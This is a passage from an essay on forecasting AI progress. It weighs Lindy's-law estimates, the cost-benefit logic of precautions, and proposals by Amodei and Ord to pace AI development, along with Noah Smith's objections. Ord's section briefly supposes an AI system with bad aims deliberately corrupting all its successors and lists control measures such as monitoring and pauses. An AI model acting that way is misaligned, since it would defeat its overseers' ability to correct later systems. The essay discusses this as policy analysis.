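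He says sceptics who claim to understand what drives AI should produce a model that covers the obvious factors, such as the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress, and explain where existing models go wrong. Those who treat AI as a black box, he argues, should start from Lindy's law, which he states as the rule that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has.

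Alexander illustrates this with two geysers. A visitor who knows only that the first geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago shouldn't expect an eruption within the hour. If the second erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely. Alexander dates the present trend in AI from 2019 and calculates that, after seven years, it has a 22% chance of ending within the next two.

That figure rests on the assumption that people are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life already past is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the trend has lasted a years, the chance that it will last at least s more is

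a/(a + s)

The chance of lasting two more years after the first seven is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance of ending within those two years. The arithmetic is correct, but "on average" is misleading. The median remaining life is seven years, whereas the mean is infinite because very long lives are not rare enough to keep it finite. If the mean remaining life is instead seven years, an early end is more likely, as the table shows.

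| Assumption | Ends within two years | Median remaining life | Mean remaining life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alexander's formula | 22% | 7 years | infinite |
| The same formula, squared | 40% | 2.9 years | 7 years |
| A constant risk each year | 25% | 4.9 years | 7 years |

The starting date makes a larger difference. Alexander says the relevant period is the time since the trend last changed shape. But METR's horizons began to double faster in 2024, about two years before he wrote. Measured from then, the law gives a 50% chance of another change within two years. It doesn't predict whether that change will be a slowdown or a further acceleration.

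An even stronger objection is that nobody is as ignorant about AI as the visitor is about geysers. Alexander's formula gives the trend a 54% chance of lasting another six years from May 2026. But the supply of electricity makes it very unlikely that computing power could keep growing at today's rate until 2032, however old the trend is. If AI is starting to speed up its own development, that would be a reason to raise the estimate instead. Alexander accepts that a real model is better than Lindy's law, which he offers only for cases of true ignorance. The law is therefore a fair reply to someone who says only that exponentials become S-curves, but a poor way to forecast AI.

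His division of the burden is also incomplete. Believers still have to say where the dangerous level is, because the graph he uses to explain the dispute labels it only as "High".

### The cost of each mistake

Suppose the dangerous level is 100 times today's, so the trend must last another 27 months to reach it. Alexander's formula gives this a 76% chance if the trend is seven years old and a 47% chance if it is two years old. Whether this difference matters depends on the proposed response to the danger.

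A precaution is worth taking if

pD > C

where p is the chance that the trouble comes, D is the damage the precaution would prevent, and C is its cost. If the precaution costs a twentieth of the damage it would prevent, it is worthwhile at any probability above 5%, so both estimates recommend it. If it costs half as much as the damage, the line is at 50%, and the two estimates give opposite advice. The choice of curve therefore matters most for expensive measures. People who disagree about it could still agree on cheap ones, such as requiring companies to report how fast their models are improving.

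In 1976, the United States government started vaccinating the whole country against swine flu after an outbreak at an army base, but no epidemic followed. More than 40 million people were vaccinated before the programme stopped, and roughly one in every 100,000 of them developed a paralysing illness, Guillain–Barré syndrome, as a result. Failing to prepare for an epidemic that does come can do far more harm. When the number of people infected doubles every three days, waiting a week multiplies it by five.

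People who fear an intelligence explosion put most weight on D, because they think it could include human extinction. Even a small p then justifies a large cost. Taken alone, this reasoning would justify almost any measure against any catastrophe someone could describe, however unlikely. But D counts only the damage a measure would prevent, so a measure's supporters also have to show that it would work.

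If Kurzweil is right about medicine, C is enormous. About 60 million people die each year, so even one year's delay would be among the most harmful precautions ever taken. Sceptics such as Modis and Marcus have a third reason to hesitate, because they think p is small in the near future. If they are right, most of the money and attention would be wasted. A small p doesn't quite settle the matter for someone who thinks like Ito, though, because a stock that overshoots a nearby ceiling can do damage without any explosion.

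It may be impossible to wait for better evidence before starting a precaution, even an expensive one. If preparation takes two years and the stock doubles every four months, it has to begin six doublings before the danger, when the stock is at about 1.6% of the dangerous level. Suppose the stock is following an S-curve that levels off at half the dangerous level. When preparation has to begin, the stock is at only 3% of its ceiling and is growing only 3% more slowly than an exponential. Nobody could measure a difference that small in AI capabilities, so people have to decide whether to prepare before the data can show whether they need to.

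A government can reduce this problem by preparing an expensive measure early and using it only if a warning sign appears. The sign has to appear before the harm does, as infections rise before deaths do in an epidemic.

### Calls to pace AI development

In a September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Coordinating the pace would weaken the reinforcing loop directly, the kind of intervention Meadows usually preferred. The evaluators would strengthen a balancing loop, because outsiders would learn of problems sooner.

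In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives several reasons for wanting recursive self-improvement to go more slowly. It would probably speed up AI capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, a company's deliberation, or society's ability to understand and respond. A single AI system with bad aims could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Each new model would be a bigger jump, so people would have less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. A lead of a few months would become a much larger lead in capability, making it more likely that one developer wins everything.

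He lists possible restrictions without recommending one: monitoring, human control, a monthly limit on capability gains, compulsory pauses at set levels, and bans on some approaches. If the monthly limit were a percentage, it would reduce hyperbolic growth to exponential growth at most. A compulsory pause would work more like epidemic restrictions, since growth could resume at its old rate when the pause ended.

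People may find it hard to appreciate the benefit of slowing exponential growth. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes an experiment in which participants estimated the number of cases under fast and slow growth, and how many cases the slowdown would avoid. Between 66% and 76% of them, depending on how the researchers presented the growth, gave a number of avoided cases smaller than the difference between their own two estimates. They underestimated the benefit of slowing down by more than their misjudgement of growth would explain.

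Over four years, a capability that doubles every four months grows about 4,000-fold, while one that doubles every eight months grows 64-fold. But the slower capability reaches the 4,000-fold level after eight years, so someone who compares dates sees only a four-year delay.

The economics writer Noah Smith concludes that pacing would achieve little. If some level of AI is enough to set off an intelligence explosion, halving the pace would delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could arrange one, though he is slightly more optimistic than Vinge about a slowdown. He also doesn't expect AI safety research to keep up after an explosion begins, however much time researchers have had beforehand.

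This is a serious objection to a temporary slowdown that ends before the dangerous level. It is weaker against a limit that stays in force, because companies would still be under the limit as they approached the explosion. A delay of a few years also allows time for some kinds of preparation. If a regulator needs three years to write and enforce a rule, moving the danger from two years away to four would let it finish in time.

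Competition is harder to answer. A company that slows down alone loses revenue and some of its ability to buy chips, while its rivals keep both. Slowing one loop can also leave others running. If companies paused the training of new models but kept building data centres, they could train much larger models as soon as the pause ended, which would undo some of the delay. Both problems are reasons for Amodei's proposals to include coordination, but they also show how many conditions a successful slowdown would have to meet.

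### Large change without an explosion

Smith also doubts that an intelligence explosion deserves so much attention. He points out that AI went from unreliable addition to research mathematics in three years, and nobody calls that an intelligence explosion. If progress continues at its present rate, he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years. People would then have to deal with something like Vinge's superhuman machines even if the growth rate never rose.

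Smith adds that the economy may not change smoothly even if AI improves smoothly. A technology usually isn't worth adopting until it reaches a certain level of usefulness. Once it is adopted somewhere, it quickly makes its full contribution to productivity there. Smith cites studies of electrification and of computerized machines, and describes the result as many small, local Singularities.

Suppose a third of office jobs became suitable for automation as AI's time horizon rose from a working week to a working month. If the time horizon doubled every four months, this rise would take about eight months. Office workers would experience a sudden break, even though the time horizon was following an ordinary exponential curve, which might turn out to be the early part of an S-curve that levels off at a time horizon of a few months.

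How fast the whole economy changes depends on whether such thresholds fall close together. American factories took about three decades, from roughly 1900 to 1930, to replace most of their steam power with electric motors, because each owner switched when it suited them. AI software needs fewer new buildings, but agents that fail at one short task in five will take a long time to become reliable enough for some jobs.

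Smith goes further and says it isn't obvious why an explosion would be more dangerous than the rapid progress already under way. Ord's point about larger jumps is one answer. During the three years in which models went from bad arithmetic to research mathematics, companies released many intermediate models, and users found faults that developers could correct in the next one. If the same improvement took three weeks, there might be no intermediate model for anyone to use.
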